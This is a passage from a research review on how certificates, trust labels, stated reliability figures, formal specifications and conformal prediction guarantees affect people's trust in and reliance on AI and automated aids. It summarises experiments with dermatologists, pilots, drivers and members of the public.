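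The certificate did make people more disappointed when the system was unreliable, and those who were more disappointed tended to trust it less. Users of the unreliable system, unlike Tausch and colleagues' participants, had seen it fail at the task they were using it for, which could explain why expectation violation appeared here and not with the robo-adviser. The researchers could assign the certificate and the reliability but not the disappointment, so it is less certain that disappointment reduced trust than that the certificate increased disappointment.

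The certificate also significantly raised relative AI reliance among people with the unreliable system. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who was initially wrong adopts correct advice. OwnYourAI calls this increase more appropriate reliance. People who have seen a system make mistakes may reject even its good advice, and a certificate might stop them from giving up on the system too soon.

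But a rise in this ratio alone does not show that reliance became more appropriate, because the ratio also rises when people simply defer more, like the clinician in the first section who follows the system in every disagreement. In the bacteria task, reliance became more appropriate if people kept rejecting wrong advice as often as before, but OwnYourAI reports an improvement only in how often they followed correct advice.

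### Seals that did not raise trust

The other test of a proof also found no general effect. *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), found that seals did not generally change how much participants trusted an AI system. Tausch and colleagues, whose team included Wischnewski, report that this was also true of a seal that guaranteed a mathematical proof. Participants understood the verification seals least, but they wanted verification most for an AI system.

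Seals increased trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. This fits the idea that people extend their trust in an issuer to what it certifies. But researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, so participants who trusted the issuer may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their response to a seal.

OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* reports an experiment in which 436 participants used an AI guide that recommended breakfasts, and then saw an explanation of how it worked, a certification seal, both or neither. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither. The seal also did not make people feel that they understood the guide better (3.34 compared with 3.35).

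The explanation increased participants' knowledge. Those who saw only the explanation averaged 8.50 out of 11 on a test, 0.62 more than those who saw neither the explanation nor the seal. Those who saw both averaged 8.75. Yet none of these groups trusted the guide significantly more. This doesn't mean the explanation failed, because learning how a breakfast guide works might give a person no reason to trust it more. An intervention can also improve reliance without raising average trust if people trust the system more in some cases and less in others. The trust scores in this study could not show whether this happened.

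### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues found that a certification label clearly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. They surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants. Participants rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned it.

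| | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but they are hard to attribute entirely to the label because no control group rated the uses twice without hearing about it. Between the two ratings, participants also had to say how important the label's criteria were to them and whether the label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. By then, most of them could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. The foundation behind the label, the Swiss Digital Initiative, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, but the researchers conducted the study independently of the foundation.

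The label was real and designed for digital services in general. Auditors award it on 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. "Reliability" here includes keeping the service running. A patient who sees the word on a diagnostic program could easily read it too broadly, as meaning that the diagnoses are usually right.

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven indicated that the security criterion covered what they had in mind, eight indicated this for reliability, and only two for fair user interaction. Some noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy and warned that it could encourage "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. The researchers recommend that labels include performance figures or appear alongside them.

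De Almeida and colleagues found larger effects in three experiments. In the first, 128 people, mostly in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a label for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it. The researchers measured cognitive trust (belief that the system is competent) and affective trust (belief that it is caring and principled) on scales from 1 to 7. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points and affective trust by 0.84. People's stated intention to use such systems rose by 1.10 points, and the increase in trust statistically accounted for this rise.

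The second experiment, with 232 people, repeated the comparison and added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63, so people responded to the label's content as well as its presence. But a list of qualities such as fairness and safety praises the system as well as describing it, and the experiment did not test a label that listed limits. It therefore leaves open whether people respond to the terms of a guarantee or just to more praise.

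The size of these effects varied between experiments. The simple label's effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same system and recruited people through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, which used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by only 0.77 points. This figure is probably the best guide to how the general public would respond.

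### Less trust in systems without a label

The third experiment also tested whether a label on one system affects trust in another. Each participant judged two AI systems. Some participants saw a label on one of the two, and the rest saw no labels. The unlabelled system scored 3.92 for cognitive trust among people who also judged a labelled one, and 4.21 among people who did not. Intention to use it was also lower in the first group, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Affective trust did not differ significantly.

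Whether people were right to rate the unlabelled system lower depends on why it had no label. Suppose that half of all systems are sound. If 90% of the sound systems and 10% of the unsound ones have a label, an unlabelled system has a 10% chance of being sound. If the label is new, and only 20% of the sound systems and 2% of the unsound ones have it, an unlabelled system has a 45% chance of being sound, close to the 50% for a system about which nothing is known. The chance that a labelled system is sound is almost the same in both cases, at 90% and 91%.

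Scharowski and colleagues also point out that while labels are voluntary, the public cannot tell whether an unlabelled product failed its audit or was never audited. People who avoid unlabelled systems in the early years of a certification scheme may therefore be giving up many that would serve them well. A label on one system can lead to disuse of others even if people's trust in the labelled one is accurate.

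### Why the results disagree

The table compares the studies on two features that might explain why their results differ. Trust rose with a certificate or label in some studies but not in others. The studies did not all use the same scale, so the numbers show the direction of the effects better than their relative size.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tausch and colleagues | Investing an inheritance | FinBot with no assurance | None detected |
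| OwnYourAI | Choosing breakfast | No seal or explanation | None detected |
| OwnYourAI | Identifying bacteria | The same task without a certificate | Up 0.34 before use, no direct effect after |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Six uses, from music to medicine | The same person's earlier ratings | Up 6.6 to 9.1 out of 100 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first two experiments | Applying for a job | No mention of a label | Cognitive trust up 0.95 to 2.63 |
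| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Jobs, degrees, music and series | A system described as uncertified | Cognitive trust up 0.77 |

Differences in stakes explain little of the disagreement between these studies. OwnYourAI suggests low stakes as one reason for its null result, since a seal on a breakfast guide may not seem worth reading. Scharowski and colleagues found that a label raised trust more when the stakes were high, and 63% of their participants preferred to have the label for high-stakes uses, compared with 22% for low-stakes uses. But trust ratings for low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise. Measured as a share of the distance left to 100, trust rose by 18% at high stakes and 20% at low stakes. De Almeida and colleagues varied the stakes directly and found that they made no significant difference to the label's effect. Neither assurance raised trust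 in FinBot, even though that scenario involved an inheritance of €100,000. Stakes might matter more if people had real money or a real job to lose, which nobody in the scenario studies did.

When asked, people say the issuer matters. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 49% of answers named government as the body that should award a label, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. OwnYourAI mentions the unfamiliar seal as a possible reason for the result with the breakfast guide. But a familiar issuer is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to raise trust. TÜV is one of the best-known certifiers in Germany, yet its certificate did not raise trust in FinBot, while de Almeida and colleagues' invented label raised trust among people who also mostly lived in Germany.

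The tipping point above which a label is supposed to add nothing does not explain the different results of these two studies either. Without any assurance, trust in FinBot was 54% of the way up its scale. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, where the label worked, cognitive trust in the unlabelled system was also about 54% of the way up.

The choice of comparison group matters more for interpreting the positive results. In that third experiment, its members read that some AI systems had earned a label and that the one they saw had not. The researchers did this so that everyone would know labels existed, but the measured effect may therefore combine a benefit from the label with a penalty for lacking one. That penalty can't explain all the positive findings, because the label also raised trust in the first two experiments, where the comparison group read nothing about certification.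 The greater worry in those experiments is that the samples consisted of acquaintances and social media users.

How the guarantee was described to participants may explain more. De Almeida and colleagues described their label as a sign that a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and then measured trust, so anyone who accepted the description would have to give a higher score. Tausch and colleagues told the certificate group that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Participants who believed this had little reason to trust FinBot's results more, so their unchanged trust may have been the right response. No study has yet tested this explanation by giving two groups the same certificate and telling only one about its limits.

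How successful certification appears also depends on which outcome researchers measure. When Scharowski and colleagues asked people directly, 81% said they preferred an AI with a label and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions, but the same people's trust rose by less than 10 points out of 100. In the robo-adviser study, where participants had to commit imaginary money, the researchers could not detect an effect. Answers to questions about preferences may show only that people would take a certificate if they had to give up nothing for it, and they might still ignore it afterwards.

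Only the bacteria study measured reliance according to whether the advice was correct. To find out whether a certificate improves people's decisions, a certifier would need to measure reliance this way in the people who will use the system. In another summary, OwnYourAI reports that some experts already want to go further and have the certification of AI for medical decision support assess how the doctor and the system perform together. Such certification would have to test the user's reliance rather than assume it.

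## Experiments that tell operators how reliable their automation is

Experimenters have measured behaviour more often in an older line of research, in which they tell operators that their automation is right in, say, 75% of cases and then watch them work with it. None of these experiments involves a certificate or a proof, but a stated reliability figure is the closest thing to a guarantee that operators regularly receive in a laboratory. Like a guarantee, it is a claim about the system that they get in advance and cannot check at the time.

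These experiments can show whether telling people beforehand how reliable an aid is changes what they expect and do, how long the change lasts, and what happens when the claim is wrong. They can't show how people read a guarantee's conditions, because a figure such as 75% is an average that allows for failure in any case, whereas a proof rules out certain failures, but only where its assumptions hold. Laboratory aids also fail far more often than certified systems. If an aid failed once in 10,000 uses, most participants would never see it fail. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of about 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one, and several of the aids described below are close to that threshold.

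### Wrong figures

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people automation that was right 75% of the time, along with a second task to do at the same time. They told one group that the automation was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the group told 90% did not differ detectably from the true figure. The group told 60% still underestimated the automation at the end, after two days in one experiment and four in another. Yet the groups differed little in how much they used it.

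Arithmetic explains part of this asymmetry. Suppose someone sees the automation fail 10 times in 40 uses. That record is about 40 times as likely if the reliability is 75% as if it is 90%, but only about seven times as likely as if it is 60%. Experience therefore refutes the inflated figure of 90% faster. It should eventually refute the low figure of 60% too, so an error that lasts four days needs another explanation. Perhaps people who expect failures notice and remember them more.

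This result is awkward for developers, because a cautious reliability figure may leave users with a lasting low opinion of the system, while an inflated one does little lasting harm if failures are common enough for users to correct their expectations.

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, did find an effect on behaviour, but it was temporary. In the last of their three studies, younger and older adults ran a simulated warehouse with an automated alerting system. Subtle differences in how the system was described initially changed how much people depended on it. The effect survived some failures, but disappeared as people gained experience and based their dependence on the errors they encountered when an alarm sounded. The two age groups behaved similarly, although the older adults depended on the automation more.

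### Introductions to a self-driving car

A temporary effect can still be serious if a single failure can cause harm. In one driving experiment, 40 people spent 17 minutes on a motorway in a car that drove itself but needed them to take over in situations it could not handle. Beforehand, each of two groups received information designed either to raise or to lower their trust in the car. The group given the trust-raising information looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at a task unrelated to driving, than the others did.

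Partway through the drive, the drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle. Those with the trust-raising introduction took 1.15 seconds longer to do so on average, and came 0.93 seconds closer to a collision. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

The introductions were general descriptions, so this is evidence about promises and warnings more than about reliability figures. No group received neutral information, so it is unclear whether the promise did harm or the warning prevented it. But the result fits with the warehouse study. People there had many chances to revise their first impression, while the drivers faced one dangerous event, and what the drivers had read still affected how they handled it.

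### Which percentage to give

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* concludes from earlier research that people tend to rely on an aid more appropriately if they know how reliable it is. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, consider the evidence mixed and suggest this is partly because researchers have given people different kinds of percentages.

They give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then among 10,000 bags the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 threats and for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 95 of those 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. Of the 9,410 bags that pass without an alarm, only 5 contain a threat, so silence is almost always right. An officer who knows only that the scanner is "95% accurate" could easily think that an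 alarm is almost certainly real.

Du and colleagues tested three kinds of information on 60 students. The students used a joystick to steer simulated drones while an automated detector searched the drones' photos for a threat. They had to leave the steering screen to check a photo themselves. Each student worked with two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time.

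One group knew these overall figures. Another knew the predictive values, which are the chance that an alarm is real (54% or 78%) and the chance that there is no threat when the detector is silent (92% or 97%). The last group knew the share of threats that set off the alarm (the hit rate, 87% or 93%) and the share of safe cases in which the detector stays silent (the correct rejection rate, 69% or 89%).

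| Information | Silences left unchecked, 74% detector | Silences left unchecked, 90% detector | Total score, 74% detector | Total score, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The group given the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two. This group found threats about as well as the others, but checked so often that they steered worse. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

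Du and colleagues also argue that the predictive values brought reliance close to the ideal, which they take to mean leaving 92% of silences unchecked if silence is right 92% of the time. This ideal is mistaken because people can't tell which 8% of silences are wrong, so someone who checks 8% of silences at random will find only about 8% of the missed threats. The best policy is to check every silence or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. The scores are therefore better evidence than the checking rates, and they show no significant advantage for predictive values over a single overall figure.

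Many guarantees take the form of a hit rate, since they state that the system responds whenever a certain danger is present. If a proof raises the hit rate to 100% under certain conditions, then silence under those conditions always means that the danger is absent, no matter how common the danger is, and the user has nothing to calculate. But the user still can't tell from the guarantee how many alarms are false, and with a hit rate below 100% the user also has to know how common the danger is. Du and colleagues point out that doctors are often told only the hit rate of a new test.

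### One overall figure or a figure for each case

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right in a particular case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots do better with information about the current case. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half received continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

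Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Every group received some reliability information, so the experiment doesn't show whether the overall figure was better than no information.

An earlier paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no icing aid, one that displayed the aircraft's status, or one that displayed commands. Accurate information from either aid helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, especially if it came as a command. ACAS X advisories are also commands, so a pilot who follows one outside the conditions covered by the proof could likewise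 do worse than with no advisory.

How much it helps to show operators an aid's confidence in each case depends on how widely that confidence varies. Suppose a pilot is right 70% of the time on her own and her aid is right 80% of the time. If she knows only these figures, she should always follow the aid. Suppose the aid then displays 95% confidence in half the cases and 65% in the rest, and these figures are accurate. If she follows it in the first half and decides for herself in the second, where she is still right 70% of the time, she will be right in 82.5% of cases overall. But if its confidence varies only between 75% and 85%, she should still follow it every time, so the display doesn't improve her accuracy.

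A guarantee whose conditions a pilot could check in flight would be an extreme version of such a display. The pilot would know that the automation was almost certain to work when the conditions held, and would have no assurance otherwise. Prediction sets list several possible answers and contain the right one at a guaranteed overall rate. They can also vary from case to case, since a longer list indicates a harder case.

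Not every experiment has found a benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that confidence information did not help people use an aid more accurately, decide faster or feel less burdened. The paper suggests that such information may matter more when people have another task to do and less time to check the advice. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were in that position because they also had to fly an aircraft.

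People may also interpret the same confidence figure differently depending on the aid's reputation. In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether they contained a target. An aid then displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that there was one, which matched how often targets appeared. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, while others read that it was obsolete and had inferior scores.

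When the images were clear, this description made no significant difference. When they were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students reported a target in 66% of cases if they had read that the aid was advanced and 53% if they had read that it was obsolete. False alarms rose from 58% to 68%. Yet 50% confidence means the same whatever the aid's test scores, so the flattering description gave people no reason to report more targets. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to adding a certificate to a reliability figure. It suggests that the certificate would have most influence when people can't see the evidence clearly.

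Pilots may not want to weigh confidence figures in an emergency. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three experienced pilots two designs for an AI tool that helps choose an alternative airport. All three said they would use it only if they could depend on it. One said that worrying about miscalculations would take more effort than making the decision himself. The two airline pilots stressed that they never trust a tool blindly, and two of the three mentioned the danger of trusting it too much.

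One of the pilots added that he could defend himself in court by showing that he had followed an officially certified tool. If others think this way, certification could increase reliance without increasing trust, contrary to theories in which assurances affect reliance only through trust. Three interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but experiments that measure only trust would not detect such an effect.

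### Clinicians who know the figure, and clinicians who see the errors

A reliability figure may also have little effect on experts who prefer their own judgement. Küper, Lodde and colleagues told 223 dermatologists that an AI system was 80% accurate (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). For each of 24 skin lesions, the dermatologists judged whether it was benign or malignant, saw the system's advice, and could then revise their answer. The system was wrong on five lesions, and the dermatologists didn't learn which until the end.

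The dermatologists were right in about 64% of cases working alone and about 65% with the advice. They would have been right in 79% if they had always followed the advice.

Their relative AI reliance was only 10%, since they adopted the correct answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases in which they were wrong and the system was right. Their relative self-reliance was 86%, since they kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases in which they were right and the system was wrong. The second figure is high because they rarely changed their answers at all. They gave up right answers for wrong advice at a higher rate (14%) than they gave up wrong answers for right advice (10%).

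The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong, even if a doctor had good reason to be unsure. Every group also knew the 80% figure, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing it had any effect. It does show that an accurate figure is not enough to make experts follow a system that outperforms them on the task. Dermatologists who trusted the system more adopted more of its correct advice but also resisted less of its wrong advice, as one would expect if trust increased reliance on all of its advice.

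Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found the opposite problem. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system that was deliberately wrong for 11 of the patients. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They chose correctly in 66% of cases, which is better than the 52% they would have scored by rejecting everything, but still too low to be safe.

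These clinicians did not have to commit to a diagnosis of their own before they saw the advice, which may be one reason they accepted more of it than the dermatologists did. Most were also nurses judging diagnoses, and the researchers did not set out to test how well they could diagnose patients unaided. They rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, but they often accepted advice they trusted less.

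The advice was wrong half the time, and the clinicians learned after every case whether it had been correct. Their trust still fell by only about half a point over the 21 cases, and only in one of the two sets of cases the researchers used. This suggests that experience can be slow to change people's attitudes toward an unreliable system.

### Accuracy scores that are true only in tests

A reliability figure can be correct for the test that produced it but wrong for the system in use. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this problem experimentally in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a skin lesion, a loan application or a hotel review, and could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad ones, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time, but a third of them had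 the same high accuracy score as the good systems. These lemons had done well in tests but did badly in use because of flaws in their data.

Of the 330 participants, 150 saw no scores and 150 saw the accuracy scores. The other 30 also saw the quality of each system's data, which revealed every lemon.

Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how often a system with a high score is right. If six of the ten systems are lemons, four good systems and two lemons have high scores. A system with a high score is then right (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) / 6 = 65% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so people would be right more often if they delegated to such a system.

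| Lemons among the ten systems | Random system is right | System with a high score is right | Best choice for those who see scores | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Delegate | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Delegate | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | Decide alone | 33% |

The last column combines people who saw no scores with those who saw accuracy scores, because the two groups delegated at similar rates. Accuracy scores helped people choose between systems. People who saw them picked fewer lemons and got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was not significant. But the scores did not help people decide whether to delegate at all. People delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when almost all were bad.

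In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions to it. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right over the 30 rounds than they could have. Like the dermatologists, they underused a system that was better than they were. Distrust of AI, overconfidence or a wish to stay in control could each explain this, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

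Participants who saw no scores also did not get significantly better at estimating the number of lemons, despite 30 rounds of feedback. But the ten systems changed every round, so participants could learn only about the market as a whole. A nurse who uses the same certified pump every day has a better chance of learning how it behaves.

### When failures are too rare to correct the figure

Experience overrides a stated figure faster when failures are more frequent. Barg-Walkow and Rogers' participants worked with automation that failed in a quarter of uses, and a day was enough to correct the inflated figure. If a manufacturer instead stated a reliability of 99.99% when the truth was 99.9%, a user would need about 2,600 uses, on average, to gain evidence against this figure as strong as 40 uses gave against the claim of 90%.

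Until the first failure, experience also strengthens a user's belief in the inflated figure, even if she reasons perfectly, because a run of 1,000 uses without a failure is about two and a half times as likely if that figure is true. If she uses the system as rarely as pilots would use Storath and colleagues' airport tool, she may never gather enough evidence to change her mind. One pilot in their study recalled only four or five diversions in 12 years.

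When failures are rare, people who are told an accurate failure rate can still come to underestimate it. In laboratory tasks, recent outcomes strongly affect people's estimates of how reliable automation is. A simple learning rule captures this effect: after each use, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the automation was right, or towards zero if it was wrong. Suppose a manufacturer correctly tells a user that a system fails once in 1,000 uses. She starts with that figure, and her estimate moves by 5% of the remaining distance after each use. After 100 uses without a failure, she would put the chance of failure at about 1 in 170,000, which is close to believing that the system never fails.

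Someone who weighed all the evidence equally would hardly have changed her estimate after so few uses. People differ widely in how they learn, and the 5% is only an illustration, but the two ways of learning call for different remedies. A user who reasons perfectly from an inflated figure needs a more accurate one, while a user who forgets an accurate figure needs reminders or practice with simulated failures.

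## Tests of whether people understand what a guarantee covers

To rely on a guarantee appropriately, an operator has to know which property it covers and when it applies, whereas a reliability figure gives her only one number to remember. Researchers have tested this knowledge directly by asking people what formal specifications, privacy promises, web seals and drug approvals rule out and what they leave open. People trained in formal methods should be the most likely to answer correctly.

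### Reading a specification

Few people can check a proof, but a buyer could in principle read the specification and decide whether the proved property is the one she needs. Many researchers say that people can easily interpret specifications written in formal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

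They then ran a test with 62 adults, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home without running into the red team, whose players never move. Each specification limited where blue could go and when. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about what must happen over time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey it or a plan could obey it and still lose.

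No proof was involved, but the buyer of a verified robot has to make the same judgement. Even if a proof establishes that the robot always obeys its specification, she has to work out whether obeying it is enough. Suppose the specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 moves and be home within 40. A robot could obey this and still walk into a red player, because the specification has no rule about red players.

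Participants judged 30 cases each and were right in 45% of them on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

Participants tended to think a specification guaranteed more than it did. Most of their answers were right when the specification guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, even though the question was about all plans.

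Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain their mistakes. A manufacturer who translates a specification into plain words may therefore make customers more comfortable with it without helping them notice what it omits.

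Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 who knew the most were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Thirteen people are too few to settle how well experts read specifications, and the game was new to all of them. Experts also usually leave such checks to software. But Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another team's data on students and researchers who already knew a related logic. Those participants did better overall, but they too found it harder to recognise when a sequence of events broke a rule than when it followed one.

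### Learning from a failed check

Verification software can supply the losing plan that people overlook. A model checker searches the possible states of a model for violations of a specification. If it finds one, it outputs a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in the violation.

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied how engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch cope with this output. The researchers' method gives each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The model checker then tests whether the components' contracts are together enough to guarantee the whole system's contract. This guards against one way of reading a guarantee too broadly, which is to assume that a system works because its parts do.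 A survey of 41 engineers indicated that they found inconsistencies between contracts hard to identify and formal notation hard to understand.

Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods compared raw counterexamples with explained ones. The explanations named the faulty components, highlighted the states and variables involved, and identified the conflicting requirements. Most of the engineers said they understood the problem better and faster with the explanations.

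This evidence is encouraging but weak. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the researchers were testing their own method. The comparison also relied largely on the engineers' opinions, which may not match their performance. Siu and colleagues' participants had preferred English text but did no better with it.

Counterexamples still have an advantage over certificates, because one concrete failure is easier to think about than a statement about every possible plan. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example plans alongside a specification. A successful check produces no counterexample, so a developer would have to create one, for instance by dropping one of the proof's assumptions and showing what goes wrong.

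### A guarantee about an average

Prediction sets, the lists of possible answers described in the previous section, come with a guarantee that allows for a stated share of errors. Conformal prediction produces these sets from the output of almost any AI classifier. Coverage is how often they contain the true answer.

Suppose a hospital has a program that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and wants lists that contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. The developers take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records they did not use to train the program. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. The developers use the 90th lowest score as a threshold. For a new patient, the program scores each possible diagnosis in the same way, as 1 minus its probability, and lists those that score no higher than the threshold. If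 the threshold is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so her true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the program is poor, although a worse program will usually produce longer lists.

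But the 90% is an average over all patients, and it can hide large differences between groups:

| Group | Patients | True diagnosis on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 830 | 92% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds for the hospital's patients overall, but the list has a 30% chance of omitting the diagnosis of a patient in the smaller group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found this kind of imbalance in images of skin lesions. Coverage met the guarantee overall and was higher than promised for ordinary moles, but it was too low for every other type of lesion, including melanoma, the most harmful diagnosis to omit.

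The figure is also an average over the possible samples of past patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can lead to poor coverage. If many hospitals each followed the procedure above correctly with their own 99 patients, about 6% would end up with lists that contained the true diagnosis for at most 85% of patients.

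*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) calls average coverage "easy to confuse" with coverage for a particular input, and even specialists sometimes use wording that encourages the confusion. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient, John Smith, for whom a model lists diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level. They write that his disease "is either B or D with 95% probability", although later in the same article they describe a 90% guarantee under which coverage is 94% for men and 85% for women.

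The statement about John Smith would be reasonable for a doctor who knew only that he was a randomly chosen patient. But his doctor also knows his age and sex, and can see the list itself. Some versions of the method can produce an empty list, which cannot contain the true diagnosis, so a doctor who sees one knows that the 95% does not apply to this patient.

### How people use prediction sets

In the largest experiments on prediction sets, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 members of the public for three tasks that needed no special knowledge: recognising objects photographed from awkward angles, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. One third had no help, another third saw an AI model's top three answers, and the rest saw a prediction set with about the same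 coverage. The screen described the coverage in words such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list.

In all three tasks, people with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. They chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets whose length varies may give people a better sense of when to trust them.

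As with the drone detector in the previous section, people can't tell which sets are wrong, so these matching rates don't show that they relied on the sets appropriately. Someone with no reason to doubt a particular set should always choose from it.

The experiment also can't show whether the stated guarantee helped. Both groups with AI assistance saw the coverage figure, and everyone learned the right answer after each case, so they could have noticed how often the lists included it. The prediction sets were also shorter, with about 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average instead of three, which could explain much of the improvement.

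Coverage was an average across objects, including some that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets. People who saw prediction sets for those objects tended to do worse than people who had no help, and nothing on the screen would have shown them which objects the model recognised poorly.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the guarantee's main assumption fails. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 images each, with 1,000 possible labels. They had added blur, snow or frost to 12 of the images. The images used to set the threshold had no such changes, so the guarantee didn't apply to those 12.

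When altered images were easy, people were right about 80% of the time with prediction sets and 90% with the model's single best guess. The sets were more useful for hard images. On hard altered images with relatively short sets, people were right 45% of the time with the set, 17% with the single guess and 24% with no help. But when the sets for hard images were longer, averaging 91 labels, people did about as well with no help (52%) as with the set (51%).

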